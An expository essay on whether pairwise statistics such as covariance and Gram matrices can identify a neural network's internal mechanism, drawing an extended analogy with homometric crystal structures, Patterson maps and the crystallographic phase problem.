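# Homometric structures and the limits of pairwise correlations in neural network interpretability

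## Pairwise statistics, mechanisms and identifiability

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a trained neural network to learn how it arrives at its outputs. A large network has too many numbers to inspect one by one, so researchers summarise them, often in tables that show how strongly each pair of parts rises and falls together. The question is whether someone could work out what the network does inside from a table of every pair alone.

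X-ray crystallographers have faced a similar question for much longer. A diffraction experiment gives them, in effect, the vectors between pairs of atoms, and homometric crystals have different structures but share all of those vectors. Whether tables of network activity have the same weakness depends on what the tables contain and on how "what the network does inside" is defined.

### The parts of a network

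A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic element is the unit, or neuron, which outputs one number for each input. That number is the unit's activation. To compute it, the unit takes the numbers arriving from the previous stage, multiplies each by a coefficient (a weight), adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. In symbols, a unit with weights w and bias b turns an input x into

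h = σ(w·x + b).

A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and their activations become the input of the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good on many examples. After that the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

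Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on a kind of network known as a transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe its components as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. The text comes in as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the residual stream holds a list of numbers at each token's position. Two kinds of component add to these lists. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small stack of ordinary layers that works on each position separately. An attention head moves information between positions. From the list at each position it computes three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it can draw on, and converts the matches into proportions that sum to one. The table of these proportions, with a row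 and a column for every position, is the head's attention pattern. The head then adds to each position a mixture of the values in those proportions. (People also call the proportions "attention weights", which is unfortunate, since the head computes them afresh for each text.)

### Two tables from one matrix

Recording the activations of d units in a network on n inputs gives a matrix X with one row per input and one column per unit. For example, three inputs and two units give a 3 × 2 matrix.

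| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input A | 3 | 3 |
| Input B | 3 | 0 |
| Input C | 0 | 3 |

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that such a matrix can be read as each unit's responses across the inputs or as the whole population's response to each input. Each reading has its own table of pairs, with pairs of units in the first case and pairs of inputs in the second.

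The covariance matrix compares units. To compute it, we first subtract each unit's average, which is 2 for both units here, so unit 1 becomes (1, 1, −2) and unit 2 becomes (1, −2, 1). Then, for each pair of units, we multiply their values on each input and average the products. Unit 1 with itself gives (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2, and so does unit 2 with itself. Unit 1 with unit 2 gives (1 − 2 − 2)/3 = −1, so one unit tends to be above its average when the other is below. If X_c is the matrix after the subtraction, the covariance matrix is X_cᵀX_c/n.

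The Gram matrix XXᵀ compares inputs. Each entry is the inner product of two rows of X, found by multiplying their activations unit by unit and adding the products. For A and B, this is 3×3 + 3×0 = 9.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Many researchers subtract the column averages before this step too, as *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) does. In the example, this changes the entry for A and B from 9 to −1. Either way, the size of the Gram matrix depends on the number of inputs, not the number of units, which makes it useful for comparing networks of different sizes.

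The two tables are closely related but keep different information. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses the fact that AᵀA and AAᵀ, built from the same activity matrix A, have the same nonzero eigenvalues. In the centred example, X_cᵀX_c and X_cX_cᵀ both have the nonzero eigenvalues 9 and 3, each measuring how much the data vary along one of their main directions. Shuffling the rows of X leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, so that matrix doesn't show which input produced which response. The Gram matrix doesn't change when the columns are shuffled, so it doesn't show which unit did what.

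### The order of a statistic

A unit's average activation is a first-order statistic because it involves one value at a time. Covariances and inner products are second-order, or pairwise, because they come from products of two values, and third-order statistics come from products of three. In the example, the third-order statistic that takes unit 1 twice and unit 2 once is the average product of their centred values, (1 − 2 + 4)/3 = 1.

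That last number can change while every pairwise one stays put. Take a second network that responds to A, B and C with (1, 1), (1, 4) and (4, 1). Its averages are again 2 and 2, and its centred activations are those of the first network with every sign reversed. A product of two numbers is unaffected when both change sign, so the covariance matrix and the centred Gram matrix agree with the first network's in every entry. A product of three numbers does change, and the third-order value becomes −1. (The uncentred Gram matrix also differs, since the averages are still mixed into it.)

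*Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (2022) contains a classification task of this kind, in which both classes of input have zero mean and the same covariance but third-order statistics of opposite sign. A statistical model of the network that used only means and covariances performed at chance, and adding the third-order terms removed nearly all the shortfall.

Crystallographers' data are also second-order. *Stability of Sparse Crystallographic Phase Retrieval* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) defines the autocorrelation of a pattern x at each shift v as the sum of the products x_i·x_{i−v} over all positions i. An autocorrelation therefore combines all pairs of positions with the same separation, whereas a covariance matrix keeps each pair of units separate and sums over inputs, so a theorem about one does not automatically apply to the other.

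### What counts as a mechanism

XOR, a standard toy problem, illustrates the difference between several meanings of "what the network does inside". The function takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

The *input-output function* lists the right answer for each of the four cases. An *algorithm* is a series of steps that produces those answers, and XOR has more than one. "A or B, and not both" and "A without B, or B without A" are different computations that always give the same answer. The *allocation of steps to parts* specifies which units compute "A or B", which compute "both", and how these feed into the output. From here on, *behaviour* means the input-output function alone. A *mechanism* is the algorithm together with the components that carry out each step and how they act on one another. Researchers usually write a mechanism down as a circuit,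 which Barez and colleagues define as a part of the network's computational graph, with components or features as its nodes and the flow of information as its edges.

This division roughly follows the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI systems. Marr's top level covers what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be, which is broader than a list of answers.

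The lower levels need more than recordings of activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neurons in both hemispheres of a motor area became active in a way that predicted the movement. Each hemisphere might have sustained this activity by itself, the two might have held redundant copies, or each might have depended on the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the wait. These results pointed to two coupled, partly redundant modules. Passive recording had left all three possibilities open, and a covariance matrix computed from those recordings would have left them open too.

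### Identifiability

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable, in the strict sense that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses, if different values of it always lead to different distributions of the observable data. If two values lead to the same distribution, collecting more data of the same kind does not help distinguish them.

Data usually can't identify a mechanism uniquely, so the practical goal is identifiability up to an equivalence class. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define an equivalence class as a set of hypotheses that nobody can tell apart with the interactions available. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does, so the classes depend on the measurement. If D(M) is the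 data that a mechanism M produces, two mechanisms belong to the same class when D(M₁) = D(M₂). The data identify the mechanism if any two members of a class differ only in ways that the analyst has declared in advance not to matter.

In crystallography that declaration is well established. Elser, Lan and Bendory (2017), in *Benchmark problems for phase retrieval*, list three changes to a crystal's density that leave the diffraction data unchanged: shifting it, inverting it through the origin, and reversing its sign. They call these ambiguities benign because they reflect physical symmetries and do not hinder interpretation of the structure. Homometric crystals are a harmful ambiguity because their atoms really are arranged differently. Whether an ambiguity is benign still depends on the purpose. Inversion turns a left-handed molecule into a right-handed one, so it is not benign for a chemist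 who needs to know the handedness of a drug.

Reordering a network's units, along with their weights, does not change what the network computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) also discusses positive rescaling in ReLU networks. For example, multiplying everything coming into a unit by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the output the same. Which changes preserve the computation depends on where in the network they are made. According to Barez and colleagues, one can rotate the axes of the residual stream without affecting the relevant computation, but not those of an MLP's hidden layer, because the nonlinear function there acts on each unit separately.

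Rescaling raises a complication that renaming does not, because it changes the activations, and so both tables, without changing the function. Pairwise data can therefore differ between networks that compute the same function, as well as agree between networks that compute different ones. Theiss and colleagues show both problems with small ReLU networks that solve XOR. Some networks computed exactly the same function but had nearly uncorrelated Gram matrices, while others computed different functions but had highly correlated ones. One of the ingredients is an added unit with zero outgoing weights, which contributes to the Gram matrix but does not affect the output. Highly correlated matrices are not necessarily equal, so the second result shows a looser kind of confusion than homometry, where the data match exactly.

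Some ambiguity about a network's mechanism remains even when everything in the network can be observed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR and then searched it exhaustively. They found 85 sub-networks that each reproduced the function perfectly on their own. Each sub-network had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, not counting those that differ only by swapping 0 and 1. Among networks with two to five units per hidden layer, they never found one with exactly one such interpretation. Part of this probably comes from a lenient criterion, because a sub-network qualifies if it gets the answers right when run alone, and a network with spare capacity will contain many that do. But if complete access leaves thousands of candidate mechanisms, pairwise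 data cannot be the source of all the ambiguity, and the question is how much they add.

### What each field can measure

Each wave in a diffraction pattern has a strength and a phase, which is the position of its crests. The Online Dictionary of Crystallography's *Phase problem* entry explains that the strengths can be calculated directly from the intensities that detectors record, but the phases cannot, and that the atoms' positions cannot be reconstructed without the phases. Every method of estimating the phases relies on something beyond the recorded intensities.

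*Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience* (Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko, 2022) contrasts researchers' full access to a network's internal components with their limited access to the brain. Chris Olah's note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* adds detail to this comparison. Researchers can record every neuron's responses to millions of stimuli without noise, return to the same neurons later, and read all the weights. However, Ku and colleagues observe that companies keep the weights of many leading systems private, so outsiders can often study only the systems' behaviour.

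Observing all of a system's internal activity also does not guarantee understanding what it computes. *Representation biases* (2025) gives the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data while they remain encrypted. Every intermediate result is visible, but the patterns in these results reveal hardly anything about the computation. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason to expect real networks to be less opaque.

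Analysts with full access to a network still use pairwise statistics, mostly because they are compact. A layer of 10,000 units recorded on a million inputs yields ten billion activations. Its covariance matrix has 100 million entries regardless of the number of inputs, while a full third-order table would have a trillion. Analysts choose this restriction and can reverse it. If they suspect that two mechanisms produce the same covariance matrix, they can go back to the activations, read the weights, or change a unit and observe the output, whereas a crystallographer with an ambiguous set of intensities has to get the missing information from another source.

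## Why different crystals can share one Patterson map

A crystal is a small block of atoms, the unit cell, that repeats in every direction. X-rays scatter off electrons, so crystallographers describe the cell by its electron density ρ(x), the number of electrons per unit volume at each point x. The density is high at the atoms and low between them, so a map of it would give the atoms' positions. A diffraction experiment cannot produce that map by itself because it loses the phases.

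### From electron density to intensity

Any repeating density is a sum of waves, each of which fits a whole number of times into the cell. The label h, which has one whole number for each edge of the cell, gives the number of times. The structure factor F(h) contains the strength and the phase of one wave:

F(h) = ∫ ρ(x) exp(2πi h·x) dx,

where x runs over the cell, in fractions of its edges. F(h) is a complex number, which we can picture as an arrow. Its length is the strength of the wave and its angle is the phase. If the density consists of N separate atoms, the integral becomes a sum:

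F(h) = Σⱼ fⱼ exp(2πi h·xⱼ).

Atom j contributes an arrow whose length fⱼ grows with the atom's number of electrons and whose direction depends on the atom's position xⱼ. Adding the arrows end to end gives F(h).

Adding up all the waves would recover the density, but a detector records only an intensity proportional to |F(h)|², the squared length of the arrow, so the arrow's direction is lost.

The benign ambiguities, such as shifting or inverting the whole crystal, change only the directions of the arrows. Many other phase changes also leave the intensities the same. Terauds and Baake (2012), in *Some Comments on the Inverse Problem of Pure Point Diffraction*, start with a row of identical atoms, one at every whole number, for which all the waves have equal strength. Reversing the sign of every fourth wave (2, 6, 10 and so on) keeps every intensity the same. The new structure has scatterers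 at every quarter step, with strengths ½, ½, −½ and ½ in each unit of length. At a shift of one quarter, the products of neighbouring strengths are ¼, −¼, −¼ and ¼. These add up to zero, which matches the original row, where no two atoms are a quarter of a unit apart.

Electron density is never negative, so a crystallographer would rule out the second structure immediately. Homometric crystals are harder to tell apart because both candidates consist of ordinary atoms.

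### From intensity to the Patterson map

The crystallographer A. L. Patterson spent several years looking for something useful to compute from intensities alone. In *Experiences in Crystallography*, he recalls going through the tables of contents of all the mathematical journals in the New York Public Library in 1930. Later, while he was an unpaid guest in a laboratory at MIT, the mathematician Norbert Wiener taught him to work with convolutions, in which one pattern slides across another. In 1934, three days before the abstract for that spring's physics meeting was due, Patterson realised what the convolution of a crystal with itself would look like.

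The Patterson function is the autocorrelation of the electron density:

P(u) = ∫ ρ(x) ρ(x + u) dx.

The product ρ(x) ρ(x + u) is large only when both points are on atoms, so P has a peak wherever u is the vector from one atom to another. It also needs no phases. Up to a constant factor,

P(u) = Σₕ |F(h)|² cos(2π h·u).

To see why this works, we can multiply out the squared length for N atoms:

|F(h)|² = Σⱼ fⱼ² + Σ fⱼfₖ exp(2πi h·(xⱼ − xₖ)),

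where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different atoms. Positions now appear only as differences. Each term in the second sum has the form of a structure factor for a single atom of strength fⱼfₖ at the position xⱼ − xₖ. The intensities are therefore the structure factors of an imaginary crystal with an atom at every difference vector, and the Patterson map is a picture of that crystal. This step loses nothing, since the intensities can be computed back from the map. The only loss is that of the phases.

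The formula has N² terms for N atoms, as Rossmann and Arnold (2006) note in *Introduction*, which opens a chapter on Patterson methods in the *International Tables for Crystallography*. N of these terms pair an atom with itself and fall on the origin, which leaves N(N − 1) peaks elsewhere. The map is always centrosymmetric (unchanged by inversion through the origin) because every vector from atom A to atom B has an opposite vector from B to A. Peak heights are roughly proportional to the product of the two atomic numbers, so a pair of iron atoms gives a peak about ten times as high as a pair of oxygens.

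Real Patterson maps are crowded. A crystal with a hundred atoms in its unit cell produces 9,900 peaks away from the origin, in a map cell no bigger than its own, and each peak is broader than the atoms that produce it. Rossmann and Arnold estimate that peaks must overlap once a typical organic crystal has more than five atoms in its cell. Better measurements can help with overlap but not with homometry, which remains even when every peak is perfectly sharp.

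### Four atoms on a ring

The smallest examples are one-dimensional. Suppose a crystal's cell has eight equally spaced sites in a row, numbered 0 to 7. The site after 7 is site 0 of the next cell, so we can treat the row as a ring. Now take two crystals made of identical atoms, one with atoms at sites 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the other with atoms at sites 0, 1, 2 and 5. Each has six pairs of atoms, and in both crystals the distances between them, measured the shorter way round the ring, are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4.

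| Distance | Pairs in {0, 1, 3, 4} | Pairs in {0, 1, 2, 5} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1, 3–4 | 0–1, 1–2 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 0–2 |
| 3 | 0–3, 1–4 | 0–5, 2–5 |
| 4 | 0–4 | 1–5 |

The counts agree at every distance, so both crystals have the autocorrelation 4, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 for shifts 0 to 7. The one pair at distance 4 counts twice because a step of 4 leads from either atom to the other. The values sum to 16, with 4 at the origin and 4 × 3 = 12 elsewhere.

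No rotation or reflection turns one crystal into the other, because both operations preserve the sizes of the gaps between neighbouring atoms. The gaps around the ring are 1, 2, 1 and 4 in the first crystal and 1, 1, 3 and 3 in the second. The structure factors of the two crystals have the same magnitudes but different phases, and the intensities depend only on the magnitudes.

| Wave h | F for {0, 1, 3, 4} | F for {0, 1, 2, 5} | Intensity of both |
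|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | √2 i | 1 + i | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2i | 4 |
| 3 | √2 i | 1 − i | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waves 5 to 7 repeat waves 3 to 1 with opposite phases. At wave 2, for example, both arrows have length 2 but point at right angles to each other.

The two crystals match because the sites that the first leaves empty, 2, 5, 6 and 7, are the second crystal's sites moved five places round the ring, and the empty sites have the same autocorrelation as the occupied ones. For any shift v, eight pairs of sites are separated by v. Four of these pairs have an atom at the first site, and four have one at the second. If c pairs have atoms at both, then 8 − c have at least one atom, and c have none. The same argument works whenever exactly half the ring is full. *Isospectral Configurations in Euclidean and Hyperbolic Geometry* attributes a theorem of this kind to Patterson in the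 1940s and describes an extension from rings to other symmetric networks. In music theory, a version for the twelve-note scale says that any six notes contain the same intervals as the other six.

The match depends on the ring. On a straight line, {0, 1, 2, 5} has two points a distance 5 apart and {0, 1, 3, 4} does not, but on the ring a step of 5 forwards is a step of 3 backwards. *Homometry in the light of coherent beams* (Ravy, 2013) shows that shifted versions of the same two crystals have equal intensities at the Bragg peaks, the sharp spots that come from waves fitting exactly into the cell, but not between the peaks. A sufficiently coherent X-ray beam on a small crystal makes the signal there visible, so in theory it could distinguish the two crystals.

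### Six points on a line

Ravy also gives a pair of finite sets on an ordinary line for which that would not help: {0, 1, 4, 10, 12, 17} and {0, 1, 8, 11, 13, 17}. In each set, the 15 distances between pairs of points are all different.

| Distance | Pair in the first set | Pair in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| 2 | 10–12 | 11–13 |
| 3 | 1–4 | 8–11 |
| 4 | 0–4 | 13–17 |
| 5 | 12–17 | 8–13 |
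| 6 | 4–10 | 11–17 |
| 7 | 10–17 | 1–8 |
| 8 | 4–12 | 0–8 |
| 9 | 1–10 | 8–17 |
| 10 | 0–10 | 1–11 |
| 11 | 1–12 | 0–11 |
| 12 | 0–12 | 1–13 |
| 13 | 4–17 | 0–13 |
| 16 | 1–17 | 1–17 |
| 17 | 0–17 | 0–17 |

The gaps between neighbouring points are 1, 3, 6, 2, 5 in the first set and 1, 7, 3, 2, 4 in the second, so the sets are neither shifted nor mirrored copies of each other. Their structure factors have equal magnitudes at every wave number, including those between the Bragg peaks.

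This pair shares a Patterson map even though neither set has repeated distances, so the map's 30 peaks are all separate. Sophie Piccard claimed in 1939 to have proved that no such pair could exist. The error went unnoticed until 1977, when Bloom found it and constructed this pair as a counterexample.

The table also shows where the ambiguity comes from. The Patterson map contains a distance of 4 but does not specify which two atoms are 4 apart. They are the first and third points in one set and the last two in the other. If each distance were labeled with its two points, as each entry of a covariance matrix is labeled with its two units, anyone could reconstruct the set, up to a shift and a reflection.

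### A recipe for homometric sets

Homometric sets can also be constructed deliberately. Take two sets of numbers, A and B. Let A + B contain every sum a + b of a member of A and a member of B, and let A − B contain every difference a − b. We can think of A as a motif and B as the positions of its copies. A − B keeps the motif's orientation but negates each position, which reverses the arrangement of the copies.

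The proof takes two lines. Adding positions multiplies their wave factors, because exp(2πik(a + b)) = exp(2πika) · exp(2πikb). Summing over both sets gives

F_{A+B}(k) = F_A(k) · F_B(k).

Replacing every b with −b turns F_B(k) into its complex conjugate F_B(k)*, an arrow of the same length with the opposite angle, so

F_{A−B}(k) = F_A(k) · F_B(k)*.

Both products have magnitude |F_A(k)| · |F_B(k)|. Reversing B changes only the phases, so A + B and A − B have the same intensities and therefore the same autocorrelation.

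A + B and A − B can differ by more than a shift or reflection only if neither A nor B is its own mirror image. If B is symmetric, A − B is a shifted copy of A + B, and if A is symmetric, it is a mirrored copy. The sums should also all be different, as should the differences, or two atoms will end up in the same place.

We can check this with A = {0, 1, 3} and B = {0, 4, 12}. Copies of the motif at 0, 4 and 12 give

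A + B = {0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 12, 13, 15}.

The differences run from −12 to 3, and moving them up by 12 gives

A − B + 12 = {0, 1, 3, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13, 15},

which is the same motif at 0, 8 and 12. Each set has 36 pairs. In both, the distances 1, 2 and 3 occur four times each, 4, 8 and 12 three times, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 11 twice, and 13, 14 and 15 once. Different pairs can be responsible for the same count. Three of the four distances of 1 lie inside copies of the motif, but the fourth runs between neighbouring copies, from 3 to 4 in the first set and from 11 to 12 in the second.

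The recipe works in any number of dimensions. *Homometric Point Sets and Inverse Problems* (Grimm and Baake, 2008) gives two homometric sets of 15 points in the plane. Each set has copies of a three-point motif at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (3, 3). The motif is {(0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2)} in one set and the same shape turned by 180 degrees in the other. *Homometric Model Sets and Window Covariograms* (Baake and Grimm) uses shapes made from these sets to build two models of quasicrystals, which are ordered but never repeat. The models have identical diffraction patterns, but two in every fifteen points of each are missing from the other.

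The recipe cannot produce the six-point pair directly, because six points would need a set of two and a set of three, and every set of two points is its own mirror image. It can produce the pair if we allow negative copies. If we put the motif {0, 1, 6} at 0, 4 and 11 and subtract a copy at 5, the subtracted points 5, 6 and 11 each cancel an existing point, which leaves {0, 1, 4, 10, 12, 17}. Reversing the list of places, signs included, puts positive copies at 0, 7 and 11 and the negative one at 6, which leaves {0, 1, 8, 11, 13, 17}. Rosenblatt and Seymour proved that this kind of factorisation accounts for every homometric pair of finite sets. *Using large language models to probe the limits of atom-centered structural descriptors* (Domina and Ceriotti, 2026) describes the result as holding for points with integer weights.

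Domina and Ceriotti were studying the geometric summaries of atoms that chemists feed to machine-learning models. These summaries often count small groups of atoms around a central one. With the help of language models, they found two arrangements of 9,912 atoms on a ring of 20,790 sites. Each pattern of up to seven atoms appears equally often in both arrangements, if a pattern and its mirror image count as the same. Both arrangements combine patterns on smaller rings and, as in the A + B recipe, they differ in how these components are oriented relative to each other. The counts agree until a group of atoms is large enough to be sensitive to both orientations at once.

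### Bixbyite

The first known case was the mineral bixbyite, an oxide of iron and manganese. A structure for it had already been published by 1930, but the atoms were suspiciously close together, so Pauling and Shappell (1930) worked it out again in *The Crystal Structure of Bixbyite and the C-Modification of the Sesquioxides*. The cubic cell, 9.365 ångströms along each edge, contains 32 metal atoms and 48 oxygen atoms. Because iron and manganese scatter X-rays almost equally, Pauling and Shappell treated all the metal atoms as alike.

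The crystal's symmetry and intensities put eight metal atoms at fixed sites. The positions of the other 24 depended on a single number u, a small displacement expressed as a fraction of the cell edge. The intensities determined the size of u (0.030, or about 0.28 ångströms) but not its sign.

The formula for the structure factor shows why u and −u give the same intensities from the metal atoms. For one group of waves, the 24 atoms contribute an amount proportional to cos 2π(hu + l/4), where h is even and l is odd. The l/4 shifts the cosine by an odd number of quarter turns, so it equals plus or minus sin 2πhu. This changes sign when u does. Two similar groups of waves behave the same way, and for all the others the contribution is the same for u and −u. The eight fixed atoms add nothing to the waves that change sign, so the total for each of those waves changes only in sign, and the intensity,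 which depends on its square, stays the same. Yet no rotation or reflection makes the two arrangements coincide.

Pauling and Shappell chose between the two arrangements by working out where the oxygen atoms could fit. Oxygen also contributes to the waves that change sign, so knowing the oxygen positions would have distinguished the arrangements, but the three oxygen coordinates could not be determined rigorously from the data. Pauling and Shappell therefore assumed, from other crystals, that a metal atom and an oxygen atom would never be closer than 1.80 ångströms, with a similar limit for two oxygens. The oxygen atoms could not fit within these limits if u was +0.030, but they could if u was −0.030, which gave each metal atom six oxygen neighbours at 2.01 ångströms. The intensities then calculated for the complete structure agreed almost perfectly with the observed ones. A later redetermination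 changed u only slightly, to −0.034.

So only the metal atoms were ambiguous, not the whole crystal. (Rossmann and Arnold describe the oxygen atoms as the ambiguous ones, but in the 1930 paper they are clearly the metal atoms.) Pauling and Shappell did point out that X-rays alone could not determine the structure of a crystal with atoms only in the metal positions.

Pauling later drew Patterson's attention to this case. In *Homometric Structures* (1939), Patterson showed that +u and −u give identical sets of interatomic distances, which explained the equal intensities. The word "homometric" comes from his work on this problem. His longer 1944 paper systematically treated ambiguous sets of points on rings and lines, including the crystals with eight sites per cell.

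### Order that pairs do not reveal

In all the cases so far, both members of a pair are orderly structures, and the question is which one is present. Pairwise data can also leave open whether there is any order at all. The standard example is a row of scatterers, one at each whole number, with strengths of +1 or −1. The Rudin–Shapiro sequence fixes the signs with a rule that involves no chance. To find the sign at position n, write n in binary and count the places where two 1s stand next to each other. An even count gives +1 and an odd count gives −1. The first sixteen signs are

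+ + + − + + − + + + + − − − + −

In *Can Kinematic Diffraction Distinguish Order from Disorder?*, Baake and Grimm (2008) use an equivalent rule that builds the sequence w in blocks of four signs. The first two signs of block n are both w(n), the third is (−1)ⁿw(n), and the fourth is the opposite of the third.

The autocorrelation at shift m is the average of w(n)w(n + m) over the infinite sequence. At shift 2, for example, this average is zero because the products cancel in pairs. Within a block, the first sign times the third is (−1)ⁿ, and the second times the fourth is −(−1)ⁿ. Across blocks, the third sign times the first sign of the next block is (−1)ⁿw(n)w(n + 1), and the fourth times the second sign of the next block is the negative of that.

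Let a₁ be the autocorrelation at shift 1, and let b₁ be the same average with the sign of every second product reversed. Adding up the products block by block gives a₁ = −b₁/4 and b₁ = b₁/4. The second equation holds only if b₁ is zero, so a₁ is zero too. Baake and Grimm derive similar equations that give the values at every larger shift in terms of those at smaller shifts, so the autocorrelation is 1 at shift 0 and 0 at every other shift.

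A sequence of fair coin flips has the same autocorrelation. Each sign times itself is 1, and the product of two different flips is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so its long-run average is zero with probability one. Both sequences therefore produce the same diffraction pattern, a flat background with no peaks, as Höffe and Baake (2000) observed in *Surprises in Diffuse Scattering*.

The Rudin–Shapiro sequence and a sequence of fair coin flips differ in entropy, the average unpredictability of each sign given the signs before it. The entropy is 0 for the Rudin–Shapiro sequence and log 2 (about 0.69) for the coin flips, which is the highest value possible for a sequence of two symbols.

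Baake and Grimm built a family of sequences between these extremes. They keep each sign in a starting sequence with probability p or flip it with probability 1 − p, independently of the others. A kept sign is multiplied by +1 and a flipped one by −1, so the average factor is 2p − 1. A product of two signs picks up two such factors, so every autocorrelation except the one at shift 0 is multiplied by (2p − 1)². This weakens the correlations in most sequences, but in the Rudin–Shapiro sequence they are already zero, so the whole family has the same autocorrelation. The entropy, however, is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which rises continuously from 0 at p = 1 to log 2 at p = ½. Flipping one sign in ten brings it to about 0.33.

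The diffraction pattern alone can't distinguish these sequences, so choosing among them requires another criterion. Baake and Grimm mention one possible strategy, picking the structure with the highest entropy. That would select the coin flips, which is wrong if the sample is a Rudin–Shapiro sequence. One could make such a sample by depositing thin layers of two materials in the required order.

The order is easy to detect in products of four signs. Any four consecutive signs that start at an even position contain an odd number of minuses, so their product is always −1. With coin flips, the product would be −1 only half the time. Averaged over all starting positions, the product of four consecutive signs is −½ for the Rudin–Shapiro sequence and 0 for coin flips. Ravy found no structure numerically in products of three signs.

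These results apply to averages over infinitely long sequences. In a finite sample, the autocorrelations are not exactly zero, and their values can differ between an ordered sequence and a random one. Ravy simulated coherent diffraction from sequences of 4,096 signs. The intensities from random signs followed an exponential distribution, with many weak values and a few very strong ones, while those from the Rudin–Shapiro sequence were spread almost evenly between zero and twice the average. The difference was substantial only when fewer than about a fifth of the Rudin–Shapiro signs had been flipped. Ravy also notes that truly homometric crystals are rare, but disordered materials that share the same average pair correlations are very common, especially in large systems.

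## When pairwise data do determine a crystal

Crystallographers routinely solve structures even though homometric crystals exist. Bendory and Edidin (2020) report in *Toward a mathematical theory of the crystallographic phase retrieval problem* that nearly 50,000 new structures are added to the Cambridge Structural Database each year. One reason is that homometric structures are uncommon. The other is that crystallographers seldom rely on one set of intensities alone. They already know a good deal about atoms, and they can alter a crystal and measure it again.

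### Distances with labels

The points A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (1, 1) form a trapezoid with D at (3, 1) and a kite with D at (1, −1). Both shapes have the same six squared distances between pairs of points.

| Pair | Trapezoid | Kite |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 16 | 16 |
| A–C | 2 | 2 |
| B–C | 10 | 10 |
| C–D | 4 | 4 |
| A–D | 10 | 2 |
| B–D | 2 | 10 |

Boutin and Kemper's *On Reconstructing n-Point Configurations from the Distribution of Distances or Areas* draws a pair of this kind and shows how to extend it to any larger number of points. Here, any point on the line through C and (2, 0) is equally far from both positions of D, so the lists of distances will still agree if we add it to both figures.

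With labels, the ambiguity disappears. If we measure positions from A and write d for a squared distance, the inner product of the vectors to points i and j is

pᵢ·pⱼ = ½(d_Ai + d_Aj − d_ij).

For B and D this gives ½(16 + 10 − 2) = 12 in the trapezoid and ½(16 + 2 − 10) = 4 in the kite. The inner products for all pairs form a Gram matrix, from which we can rebuild the figure one point at a time. In the trapezoid, B is at distance 4 from A, so we put it at (4, 0). C has inner product 4 with B, so its first coordinate is 1, and its squared length is 2, so its second coordinate is 1 or −1. We can choose either, because the resulting figures are mirror images. If we choose 1, D must be at (3, 1), because its inner products with B and C are 12 and 4.

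The same procedure works for any number of points in any number of dimensions. Boutin and Kemper state in *Which Point Configurations are Determined by the Distribution of their Pairwise Distances?* that two sets of points with the same labeled distances differ only by a rigid motion (they include reflections). So homometry in the strict sense requires the labels to be lost. A covariance matrix keeps its labels, so any ambiguity in it must have a different origin.

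### How rare the exceptions are

Even without labels, pairwise distances determine most sets of points up to a rigid motion. Boutin and Kemper proved this for n points in m dimensions whenever n is at most 3 or at least m + 2. For each such n and m, they construct a polynomial in the points' coordinates and show that the distances determine the set whenever the polynomial is not zero. The polynomial's zeros form a thin set with no volume, like a curve on a plane, so points scattered at random avoid it with probability one. Mathematicians call a property that holds outside such a thin set *generic*.

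The proof relies on the distances not being independent. Four points in a plane have eight coordinates, but three of these numbers only describe the figure's position and orientation. That leaves five numbers to determine six distances, so the distances must satisfy an equation. If we assign the same six distances to different pairs of points, the equation usually fails unless we have only renamed the points. The trapezoid and the kite are a special case in which it still holds.

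Four points in three-dimensional space have six distances and no such equation. Six slightly different lengths can make 30 different tetrahedra, which is why the theorem needs at least m + 2 points once there are more than three. (A Patterson map gives directions as well as lengths, so this is less of a problem for crystallographers than for someone with only a list of distances.)

But crystals are rarely generic in this sense. The polynomial is zero whenever two of the distances are equal, and every symmetric arrangement has equal distances. The theorem therefore doesn't cover symmetric arrangements, though their distances may still determine them. For example, Boutin and Kemper show separately that the distances determine any rhombus. Checking individual cases is slow, however. The number of steps in their test for n points in a plane grows as n¹¹, and their simple implementation took 72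 seconds for five points and about 16 hours for eight.

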